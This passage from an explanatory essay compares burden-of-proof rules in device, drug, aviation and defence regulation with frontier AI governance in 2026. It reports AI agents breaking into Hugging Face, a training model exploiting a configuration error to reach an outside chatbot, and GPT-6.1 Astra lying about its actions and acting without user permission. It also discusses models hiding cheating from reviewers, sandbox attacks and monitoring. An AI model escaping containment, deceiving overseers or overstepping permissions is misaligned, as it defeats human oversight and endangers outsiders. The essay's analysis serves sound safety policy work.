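| US Restatement, section 2(b) | The injured person | The injured person | The claim fails and the product can stay on sale |
| California after *Barker* | Either side | The manufacturer, once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury | The doubt counts against the manufacturer |

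## When does comparison mislead?

The EU's rail rule allows comparison only with a system that would still qualify for approval today. American law on medical devices is looser. Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute, a company can sell most moderate-risk devices once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that they are "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device that was legally on sale.

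Before 1976 the FDA generally didn't review medical devices before companies sold them. When Congress changed that, the agency had to classify all the devices already in use. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), Congress meant the 510(k) route to be temporary while the agency did this, but companies still use it fifty years later. The devices on sale in 1976 became the first comparators, although companies had never had to prove that most of them were safe or effective.

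### A hip with 95 ancestors

In 2003 the manufacturer DePuy launched the first of its ASR artificial hips, in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. *Framing the failure of medical implants* describes how the surfaces wore against each other and released tiny metal particles, and how patients began to have unexplained pain. In 2007 Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were having to replace unusually many of these hips. DePuy recalled them in 2010.

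The ASR hip implant reached American patients through the 510(k) route, which clears a device by comparing it with earlier ones (its comparators). In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the ASR's comparators, then the comparators of those devices, and so on, and found 95 devices. A company could also claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices, so the FDA could clear a new combination of parts that nobody had tried in patients. They point out that many comparators were never assessed for safety, and that surgeons have stopped using some of them because of poor results. They conclude that the FDA cleared a hip that nobody had shown to be safe and effective.

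They also think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, quotes them as saying that the high replacement rate was evident after nine months in the Australian registry, which compared the ASR with all other conventional total hips. Both the registry and the 510(k) review made comparisons, but the registry compared the ASR's performance with that of hips patients could have had instead. The 510(k) review had looked for resemblance to earlier devices, which is weak evidence of performance.

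The Institute of Medicine found that a judgement of substantial equivalence generally requires no evidence that a device is safe or effective. Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011) reports the committee's conclusion that this clearance route lacked the legal basis to be a reliable check on safety, and that the FDA couldn't make it one. The committee recommended replacing it. The FDA kept the route but has since narrowed it in places. In 2016 it began requiring full premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements. In 2019 it opened an optional version of the route in which makers of some familiar devices show that they meet fixed performance criteria. Nonbinding draft guidance from 2023 advises companies to avoid comparators with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

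Full approval is a stricter test but no guarantee either, as Redberg warns that even this process doesn't always involve randomised trials (UCSF, 2013). Requiring a trial for every new screw or catheter would also delay many useful devices for little gain. A more modest remedy is to check the evidence for the comparator first. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* likewise argues that doctors learn very little from finding two experimental therapies equally good if neither has evidence behind it. A competitor's product needs the same check, as do rivals' practices when an AI developer's safety policy refers to them.

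### Small losses that add up

Products can also get worse even when the first comparator is sound and every comparison is done honestly. The non-inferiority test for the file assistant allowed version 4 to give wrong figures 1 percentage point more often than version 3. If each later version gets the same allowance over the one before, version 8 could be 5 points worse than version 3, with a failure rate of 7% instead of 2%. Drug researchers call this drift "biocreep". *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) defines it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next trial.

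A loss of the full 5 points is very unlikely. A version that is worse by the whole margin has a 5% chance of passing, so five in a row would pass with probability 0.05^5, or about 1 in 3 million. Smaller losses are more likely to pass. Suppose each version is half a point worse than the last. With 3,400 questions per version, all five would pass only about once in 300 attempts. With 13,400 questions, all five would pass about 24% of the time, and the failure rate would have more than doubled, to 4.5%. Larger trials make this kind of drift easier because they show more reliably that each loss is within the margin.

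In 2010 the statisticians Siobhan Everson-Stewart and Scott Emerson simulated series of drug trials to find out what causes biocreep. They found that it was rare as long as the older drug worked as well in the new trial as it had in earlier ones. The danger arose when the older drug had become less effective, as it might if bacteria had become resistant to it, because a new drug could then match it without doing much.

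Badly run trials add to the risk. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* considers what happens when 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment but analysts count them in their original group. The two groups then look more alike than the drugs really are, which helps the developer, whereas a small sample does not. The chance of passing an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The paper illustrates this with four successive trials in which the last drug is 40% less effective than the original.

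Real trials provide some evidence. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment* concludes from registered and published trials that the choice of margin doesn't prevent an average loss of effect. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found a similar risk in devices. Some trials of stents and heart valves used relative margins above 1.5, so a new device could cause over 50% more bad outcomes and still pass. If five successive devices each used up a margin of exactly 1.5, the fifth would cause 1.5^5, or about 7.6, times as many bad outcomes as the device that preceded all five.

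Drug regulators try to limit the loss by using the narrower of two margins. One preserves part of the older drug's effect, typically at least half, and the other is the largest loss that doctors would find acceptable. But losses can compound if a company only has to preserve part of the immediate predecessor's effect. If each of five new drugs kept half the effect of the one before it, the fifth would keep 1/32 of the original effect, or about 3%. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper about migraine drugs, therefore recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's own placebo-controlled trials.

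The engineering firm can do something similar by keeping version 3 and testing every later version against it as well. A version that was 2.5 points worse would almost certainly fail. If version 5 is better than version 3, it should become the fixed comparator, or later versions could lose the improvement and still pass.

### The fourth generation of the 737

In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX by amending the certificate of the previous 737. The MAX was the fourth generation of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. MCAS, a new function in the flight control computer, had pushed the nose down on both flights.

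Under the "changed product rule", a manufacturer that modifies an aircraft has to show that the changed areas, and any areas the changes affect, meet the safety standards, but it doesn't have to reassess the rest. It can also use older standards in some cases, such as when the change isn't significant or meeting the new standard would be impractical. The Boeing 737 MAX therefore had to meet a mixture of standards, some of them from 1967.

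The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed this rule. The panel thought the rule worked for separate changes but didn't adequately address their cumulative effects, the interactions between systems, or the people flying the aircraft. An assessor could check each difference from the previous 737 without assessing whether the whole aircraft was safe.

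Boeing's MCAS software shows how comparison with earlier aircraft can mislead. Boeing first designed it for certain high-speed turns, then adapted it to work at low speeds, where it became much more aggressive. Boeing reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration, and nobody examined closely enough whether they still applied. As with its other models, Boeing also assumed that a pilot who felt heavy forces on the controls would immediately correct the aircraft's trim. The crews of the two flights that crashed didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. The fact that an assumption held in one aircraft is weak evidence that it will hold in another where a fault can set off several alarms at once.

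Treating the MAX as a variant was only part of the problem. The panel also found that the FAA had too few specialists on the project and knew too little about MCAS, and that Boeing hadn't consistently updated its safety documents as the function changed. The same failures might have occurred with an application for an entirely new certificate. Variants also have advantages, because engineers and pilots already know most of the aircraft well.

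FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* explains that the agency had written the rule because small changes had added up to significant differences from the original products. After the crashes, an international group of regulators proposed a change in FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022). A regulator deciding whether an aircraft needs a new certificate would compare it with the first certified version. A manufacturer could use a later version for the comparison only if that whole aircraft had met every standard in force when the manufacturer applied, with no exceptions.

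Congress had also asked whether manufacturers should lose the right to amend a certificate after a fixed time. MITRE, a research organisation, weighed the costs and benefits and advised against such a limit. It thought regulators could achieve much the same result at lower cost by identifying the safety-critical standards and deciding how far a manufacturer could negotiate over each.

Progress has been slow. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025. In July 2026, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* was still recommending definitions, including one for the "reference type design" with which the FAA would compare a changed aircraft.

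### Alternatives chosen to lose

A developer that has to present alternatives can choose ones that nobody would want. Suppose design A would kill 8 people a year and design B would kill 1. The developer of A could leave out B and compare A with C, which would kill 15, and D, which would kill 9 and cost twice as much as A. Every figure could be accurate, and A would still be the safest design in the comparison.

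The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 32 weapons programmes in *Defense Acquisitions* (2009). Ten had no formal analysis of alternatives, and 13 had compared only a few versions of one concept, such as a helicopter. Officials told GAO that such analyses had often just confirmed the sponsor's existing choice. The analysis for the Army's Future Combat System compared the options' cost and performance but assumed that the technology would work as forecast.

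Costs or delays grew badly in 8 of the 13 programmes with a narrow analysis, but in only 1 of the 9 with a broad one. If breadth made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about 2.5% of the time. Only 3 of the 10 programmes with no analysis had the same trouble, probably because several were routine upgrades. The type of programme may also explain some of the difference between narrow and broad analyses. The figures also measure money and time rather than safety.

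GAO's *Appendix XI* introduces a list of 22 good practices for such analyses. Several of them make it harder to rig a comparison:

| How to make the alternatives lose | Practice that makes this harder |
|---|---|
| Define the need so that only one design can meet it | State the need without naming a solution |
| List minor variations on the preferred design | Search widely for different kinds of option |
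| Leave rival options as rough sketches | Describe each option in enough detail to estimate its costs and benefits |
| Leave out the present arrangement | Include the status quo as a documented option |
| Drop a strong rival early | Record why each discarded option was not viable |
| Choose criteria that suit the favourite | Explain the criteria and the weight given to each |

GAO also recommends a review by an organisation outside the programme's chain of command. This is useful, but a reviewer can miss an option nobody has written down. Letting outsiders propose alternatives, as the EU does for chemicals, would help, as would letting someone who favours the rival option describe it.

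Agencies don't always follow these practices. GAO's *DOE and NNSA Project Management* (2014) found that three nuclear projects had met 6, 8 and 11 of the 24 practices then on the list. For *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), GAO reviewed 21 statements of need for large clean-up projects. Under the Energy Department's own rules, these statements shouldn't name a solution, but 11 did, including one that called for "a new mercury treatment facility". Officials saw no harm in this because they would explore other solutions later, but GAO found cases where they had failed to consider or pursue cheaper ones.

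Some of the constraints were legal. Experts told GAO that the department had passed over a cheaper, technically sound treatment for radioactive waste at an Idaho laboratory because of an existing agreement with regulators. The department spent years on another solution before suspending it. GAO therefore wants independent experts to review the need before the department agrees on a solution with regulators. A regulator who commits a developer to one design too early can cause the same problem as a biased developer.

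### A fault that neither score reveals

Two systems may also share a fault that the test can't detect. Suppose both versions of the file assistant misread old scanned tables, and the testers compiled their answer key from the same scans. The test then counts many wrong answers as right. If it detects a share s of each version's failures, the difference it measures is

measured difference = s × true difference.

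When s is 25%, a version that is 4 points worse in use appears only 1 point worse on the test. A 1-point margin on the test therefore allows a 4-point loss in use.

Such a test helps a developer who only has to show that a new system is no worse, but not one who claims that it is better, because the test will tend to hide the improvement. *Through the looking glass* describes the same weakness in drug trials. A trial that can't tell an effective drug from an ineffective one may find no difference between two drugs, which the company can present as evidence of non-inferiority.

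The European Medicines Agency suggests adding a third group of patients who receive a placebo, where possible. If the established drug does no better than the placebo, the trial can't support a claim about the new drug. Doctors often can't add this group, because withholding a treatment that saves lives would be wrong. A similar check is easier with software. As a positive control, the firm could test a deliberately damaged copy of version 3 that never reaches its employees. If the damaged copy scores as well as the original, the test is too weak to show that version 4 is as good.

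### The best of ten

Choosing from several designs causes a bias even when the test is sound and the developer discloses every result. Suppose ten new versions of the assistant all fail on 2% of questions, and testers put 1,000 questions to each. Each measured failure rate has a standard error of

√(0.02 × 0.98/1,000) ≈ 0.0044,

or 0.44 percentage points. Some versions will score better than others by luck alone. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten will be on average about 1.54 standard errors better than the truth. The winner will therefore seem to fail on about 2 − 1.54 × 0.44 ≈ 1.3% of questions, and the firm will think it has cut errors by a third when it has changed nothing.

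The remedy is to test the winner again on new questions. Its earlier luck doesn't affect the new results, so its expected failure rate on them is 2%, and the second test adds only a tenth to the number of questions. If the firm moves on to the runner-up each time a winner does badly on the new questions, it will be selecting the luckiest version again.

Real designs usually differ, so choosing the best scorer makes sense, although its score still exaggerates how good it is. If the true failure rates vary as much as the random errors do, each with a standard deviation of 0.44 points, the winner will appear about 0.96 points better than the average design, and half of that lead will be real.

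The same bias can make a new design look worse than it is. If version 3 was the luckiest of ten candidates, its old score will be too good, and an equally reliable successor will seem worse. Testing both versions on the same new questions avoids this.

### A limit and a comparison

Even a perfect comparison can't show that the better system is safe enough. If the old system kills 40 people a year and a new one would kill 35, the new one is safer, but few people would call it safe. A risk limit alone isn't enough either, because design A could meet it even when design B would prevent seven more deaths a year.

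The obvious response is to require both. Under a two-part rule, a design passes only if its risk is below an absolute limit and no available alternative is clearly better, after allowing for cost. Britain's reactor assessments already combine dose limits with a search for further improvements. With a limit of 10 deaths a year, and assuming that B is worth its extra cost, the results are:

| Options, with deaths a year | Limit alone | Comparison alone | Both parts |
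|---|---|---|---|
| A (8) and B (1) | Either passes | B passes | B passes |
| Old system (40) and a slightly better one (35) | Neither passes | The better one passes | Neither passes |
| Old system (40) and a much better one (12) | Neither passes | The better one passes | Neither passes |

The limit on absolute risk also stops drift eventually, because each version has to meet it regardless of how the previous one performed. But neither the limit nor the comparison corrects for a test that misses most failures, because such a test understates both the absolute risk and the difference in risk.

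The last row is a serious problem for the rule. Suppose the system dispatches ambulances, and switching it off altogether would cause 60 deaths a year. Every option then exceeds the limit of 10. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to shut the service down, which is the worst outcome. A regulator who rejected only the new system would leave the old one running and accept 28 avoidable deaths a year.

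The rule therefore needs an exception that allows the least harmful option for a limited time when nothing meets the limit. The main objection is that a developer who can already sell a substandard system has less reason to build a good one. Suppose a system that would kill 9 people a year, and so meet the limit, would arrive t years after a refusal but s years after a temporary approval. Compared with having that system at once, refusal costs (40 − 9) × t = 31t lives, and temporary approval costs (12 − 9) × s = 3s lives. Approval is better if

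s < 31t/3 ≈ 10.3t.

If the new system would kill 12 people a year, refusing it would save lives only if approval made the wait for the good system more than ten times as long. If it would kill 38 a year, approval would lead to 29 more deaths than the good system for each year of waiting, and would be better only if the wait were less than about 1.07 times as long as after refusal. For example, if refusal would bring a good system in five years, a delay of just over four months would cancel the benefit of approval. The exception therefore makes much more sense for a large improvement than for a small one.

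The developer, which knows the options best, should have to show that none of them meets the limit. The approval should also expire, since a temporary measure can easily last as long as the 510(k) route has. But an expiry date may not put much pressure on the developer. If no better system exists when the date arrives, the regulator again has to choose between 12 deaths a year and 40, and the developer knows the regulator will probably renew the approval. A charge that rises every year until the developer meets the limit would keep up the pressure without taking the safer system away from the people who depend on it.

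## Who carries the burden for frontier AI systems today?

An expiry date or a rising charge works only if somebody has the power to refuse. In the United States and the European Union, developers don't need a regulator's approval to train or release a frontier AI model. They mostly choose their own acceptance thresholds, write their own safety arguments and judge whether those arguments are convincing. In the second half of 2026, two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, delayed training or held back models because of doubts about safety. Meanwhile, Congress was considering several bills that would give outsiders some say.

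### What OpenAI wants before training continues

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In September, a model in training used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI Has Introduced Control Room, Which Stops an AI Model in 35 Seconds* (2026). On 28 September, the company published its first guidelines on safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

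The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. OpenAI believes a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The Hugging Face break-in shows why OpenAI wants this documentation before release, since an agent can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it.

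The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main safeguards. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating and should track whether it recognises when it is being tested. They should use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it. A monitoring system should watch the agents' actions and pause the run before they do harm. Attacking the sandbox with the model itself is a particularly good test because the attacker has roughly the abilities that the sandbox must withstand.

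Several senior managers then review the safety case, and each can veto the run if unconvinced. ITHome's *OpenAI Proposes Safety Guidelines for Frontier AI Training* (2026) lists the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If each would wrongly approve 20% of unsafe runs and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve an unsafe run only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If they all rely on the same misleading summary, the figure could be close to 20%. Vetoes can also block safe runs. If each manager would wrongly reject 10% of safe runs, again independently, the three together will block 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

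OpenAI has since built a similar presumption into its software. The Insider reports that any research task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification, and that the model must get permission from a central service, Control Room, before producing each answer. If Control Room fails, the models doing frontier research stop. But the software can only check that somebody approved a justification, not that it is sound.

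OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" because AI models develop unexpected and complicated behaviour at each new level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. While aircraft engineers can often predict how a new wing will behave from its structure and materials, AI developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do after another month of training, so evidence gathered before that training may no longer apply.

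This reason is candid, but it leaves the standard of proof unclear. If the documentation only has to move towards a safety case, reviewers need to know how far short it may fall before they must stop the run. Many items in the guidelines are also practices, whereas a safety case has to establish an outcome. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, makes a similar objection in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He thinks the list would greatly improve on current practice, but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

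By November OpenAI had gone further, announcing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review before moving from sandboxed research to use by employees, and again before public release. During research, the company relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it is not yet sure how the model will behave. After release, it relies more on the model's good behaviour.

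Feakins and colleagues think most AI safety cases start too late. They also object to dividing safety cases by stage, because decisions at one stage affect the next. For example, a model may learn during training to hide its cheating. The safety case for training may still succeed because the sandbox makes the cheating harmless, but the model keeps the habit when it leaves the sandbox. Separate reviews can deal with this only if the second team learns what the first one found.

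Outsiders also have some access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The other answers are less useful if OpenAI could not detect that reasoning.

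Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors can embarrass OpenAI over a weak safety case, but OpenAI still decides whether to proceed.

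### A model that did worse than its predecessor

On the day the guidelines appeared, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gives two reasons. The new model was dishonest more often than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about which actions it had taken. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

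It was enough for OpenAI that the model had become worse in ways that matter. The company didn't ask its safety staff to prove that these faults would cause an accident. The engineers at Thiokol had similar evidence that the booster seals performed worse in the cold, but it didn't stop the Challenger launch.

However, the decision doesn't show what OpenAI does when the evidence is inconclusive, because its tests had found a fault. OpenAI also lost fairly little by refusing. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still available, and OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further training. In the approval formula, V was high, so even modest doubt justified refusal. The company's rules would have faced a harder test if the old model had been obsolete and a rival had just released a better one. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

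OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra before its release is better evidence of how the company handles doubt. In August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), early evidence suggested that the model might have reached the company's highest level of danger for hacking. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its safeguards and alignment were good enough. More generally, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a danger threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

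This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but only for part of the argument. Treating a model as dangerous leads to stronger safeguards, and somebody must decide whether those are sufficient. The framework requires "appropriate safety margins" for that decision but doesn't specify their size. A developer could therefore be very cautious in judging a model's abilities and much less cautious in judging the filters meant to contain them.

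### Anthropic's promises and its risk reports

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that early safety policies at the leading companies included conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic's policy in 2025 also provided for an "affirmative case" about models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), which quotes the policy, this case was to identify the most immediate risks and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

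Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026 and weakened the promise to halt. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Whether an inconclusive safety argument delays a model therefore depends partly on the size of Anthropic's lead, and without a significant one the company can go ahead with the doubt unresolved.

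Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports in which it estimates the danger from its models and explains how its safeguards reduce that danger. The precedent was a pilot report in October 2025 on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its developer or users. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion, though not with every argument for it.

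An outside reviewer who can accept a conclusion while criticising the reasoning is useful, because the criticism shows which parts of the argument need work. But Claude Opus 4 had been on sale since May, so the review couldn't affect its release. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises several companies' risk reports for revealing embarrassing facts, but doubts that a legal requirement to write them would restrain a developer who wanted to evade it.

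Anthropic has since delayed a model voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the company must slow down enough to develop AI safely. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining of Its Next AI Model by More Than Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January 2027 to improve its alignment methods and its protection against theft. The company says it will wait longer if the improvements are insufficient by then.

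The delay applies the burden of proof more strongly than shelving a finished model with known faults, because nobody could yet have found anything wrong with a model that didn't exist. It also came while the developer could still change its training data and methods. But Anthropic will judge its own improvements in January, and Amodei himself says nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

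### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the idea behind the law. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own safeguards and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check their claims.

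No official has to find a model safe before its release. To win a penalty, the state must show that the company broke the law, for example by ignoring its own framework. OpenAI promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it leaves much of the assessment to "holistic judgment". The state would find it hard to prove that OpenAI had broken such a promise. A numerical limit would be much easier to enforce, so a company that writes clearer promises takes a greater legal risk.

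Companies can reduce that risk by putting their legal commitments in a separate document. One OpenAI framework meets the requirements of SB 53 and the EU code, while its older Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go beyond them. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53. This caution is understandable, but a reader who wants to know what a company must do, rather than what it plans to do, has to read the less ambitious document.

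California considered a stronger rule in 2024. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that SB 1047 would have required developers to make a reasonable safety case, but that the governor vetoed the bill. A newer bill, SB 813, would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, according to OpenAI's Chris Lehane in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). When he wrote, in September, the bill had passed the legislature and was waiting for the governor's decision. Better assessors would improve the evidence, but designating them doesn't determine what happens when they are unsure.

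The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, puts more of the burden on developers. Signing is voluntary and helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A signatory may go ahead with a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable. These are risks of large-scale harm, such as a model being used to help make biological weapons. The signatory must justify its finding and describe the conditions under which the finding would no longer hold. A developer that can't determine whether the risks are acceptable should therefore wait.

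But the developer makes the determination and reports it to the EU's AI Office, which doesn't have to approve the model. The European Commission can later impose safeguards under the Act only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Doubt is supposed to count against the developer before release, but afterwards officials who have only a vague suspicion may have to find more evidence before they can act.

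Anthropic's draft federal bill would place a heavier burden on the government. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts of what it calls an early, private draft, says that only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge to halt it. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

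Baker Botts notes that no recently disclosed incident has caused damage or deaths on that scale. The government might still have been able to act, since the test concerns foreseeable risk and a near miss can be good evidence of that. But the lack of such incidents suggests that officials would often have to argue about harm that has not happened yet, using evidence held mostly by the developer. The draft would help by requiring outside evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

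The standard of proof would matter a great deal. With L = 99 and B = 1, the basic approval formula refuses a system when the chance that it is unsafe exceeds 1%. If the judge had to find danger more likely than not, the system would stay in use until that chance exceeded 50%. There are still reasons to involve a court. An order to halt a model could disrupt millions of users, and an official might use the power to punish a company for its politics. But a judge can guard against such abuse without putting the whole burden on the government. For example, Congress could let the department impose a short pause on reasonable suspicion and require the developer to satisfy the judge before resuming.

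Amodei's November essay, at least as Mynavi News summarises it, supports more intervention than the draft. Authorities could stop training or internal use as well as release. They could also block a model that failed to meet safety standards for its level of capability, so they wouldn't always have to predict a disaster. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. If the evidence were still unclear when the wait ended, the developer could proceed unless the agency acted.

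| Arrangement | Who must persuade | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer must satisfy itself and justify its decision to the AI Office | The developer should wait, but no official has to approve the release |
| California's SB 53 | The state, if it alleges a violation | The developer can release the model |
| California's SB 813, as Lehane describes it | The process for choosing assessors doesn't settle this | The developer can still release the model |
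| Anthropic's draft federal bill | The Commerce Department must persuade a judge | The model stays in use |
| Amodei's capability standards | Depends on how legislators write them | The authority could block the model if the developer had to prove compliance |

### The same model without its safeguards

The comparison that AI developers can make most easily is between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Bowen and colleagues want companies to report both results. The test without safeguards measures what a person could do after getting around them or stealing the model. The test with safeguards measures what an ordinary user can get the model to do. Bowen and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

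| Abilities without safeguards | Response to dangerous requests with safeguards | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses | Probably safe to release, even for users to modify |
| Not dangerous | Often complies | May be safe now, but later models need better safeguards |
| Dangerous | Refuses | May be safe behind a controlled service, with protection against theft |
| Dangerous | Often complies | Not safe to release in any form yet |

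Suppose two models each help with 1% of dangerous requests when their safeguards are on. Without safeguards, the first would help with 60% and the second with 2%. If attackers can disable the safeguards in one attempt out of ten, the first model helps in

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 1% = 6.9%

of attempts, and the second in only 1.1%. The usual test result is the same for both, although one is about six times as likely to help a determined attacker.

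In 2025 Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely published test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for its o1 model. Google had published results only with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic had concentrated on a version of its models that seldom refused requests. Meta's statement about chemical and biological weapons was too vague for readers to know which version it had tested. Outside evaluators generally reached models through the companies' public services, so they had mostly seen them with the safeguards on.

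Bowen and colleagues think a safety case isn't enough to fill this gap. They read a 1997 British defence standard as saying that testing only has to confirm one compelling argument for safety and can then stop. Feakins and colleagues call this effectively a straw man, because military engineers continue to review equipment until they take it out of service. Feakins and colleagues are right about defence practice, but their answer deals mainly with how long assessment continues, while Bowen and colleagues are also concerned with how much it covers. A developer could update its safety case for years, relying throughout on evidence that the model refuses dangerous requests, without showing how dangerous the model would be if the refusals failed. A reviewer can prevent this by requiring tests of both the refusals and the danger if they fail, which the safety case method allows.

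However, both tests concern a single design, so they show how much the safeguards achieve but not whether a different model would need fewer.

### Predecessors and rivals

The EU code gives developers an incentive to compare a new model with an earlier one. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, its developer doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk. A model can serve as a reference model if it has completed the code's full assessment with acceptable results. The developer must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no good reason to doubt its safety.

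The new model must not create materially different ways for the harm to happen. Its scores on relevant benchmarks (standard tests of ability) must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's. The developer must also know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially. These conditions are stricter than those that let the ASR hip onto the American market, because the code requires examining the reference model's safety as well as its resemblance to the new one.

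The exemption will seldom apply to a model that is clearly more capable than anything before it, because that model will score higher on the benchmarks. It is more useful for a smaller or cheaper version. The requirement to consider behaviour also matters, as GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates, because a model can be no better than its predecessor at designing a weapon and still be more likely to deceive its users. But the developer makes this comparison before any external evaluator is involved, and a difference won't count as known if nobody has looked for it.

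Comparing models from different companies is harder. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models in most respects, but that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one set of tests of whether models invent facts. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often but gave more wrong answers.

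That result shows why a single safety ranking can mislead. A model that declines 70% of questions will invent few facts, but its users may turn to a less reliable source for the answers. The companies also designed their tests around their own models and knew much less about how to get the best results from the other company's. They had set no non-inferiority margin, and no release depended on the result because the models were already on sale. The exchange was valuable mainly because outside testers with different habits can find faults that the developer's own tests miss.

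### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Some developers' policies also let them use a rival's behaviour to justify weaker safeguards. The main example is the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another company releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) connected the change to commercial pressure to release models quickly.

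To relax its safeguards under the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its protections stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar provision. Version 3 applies a related idea to pausing, making Anthropic's response to a danger depend on whether competitors are close behind.

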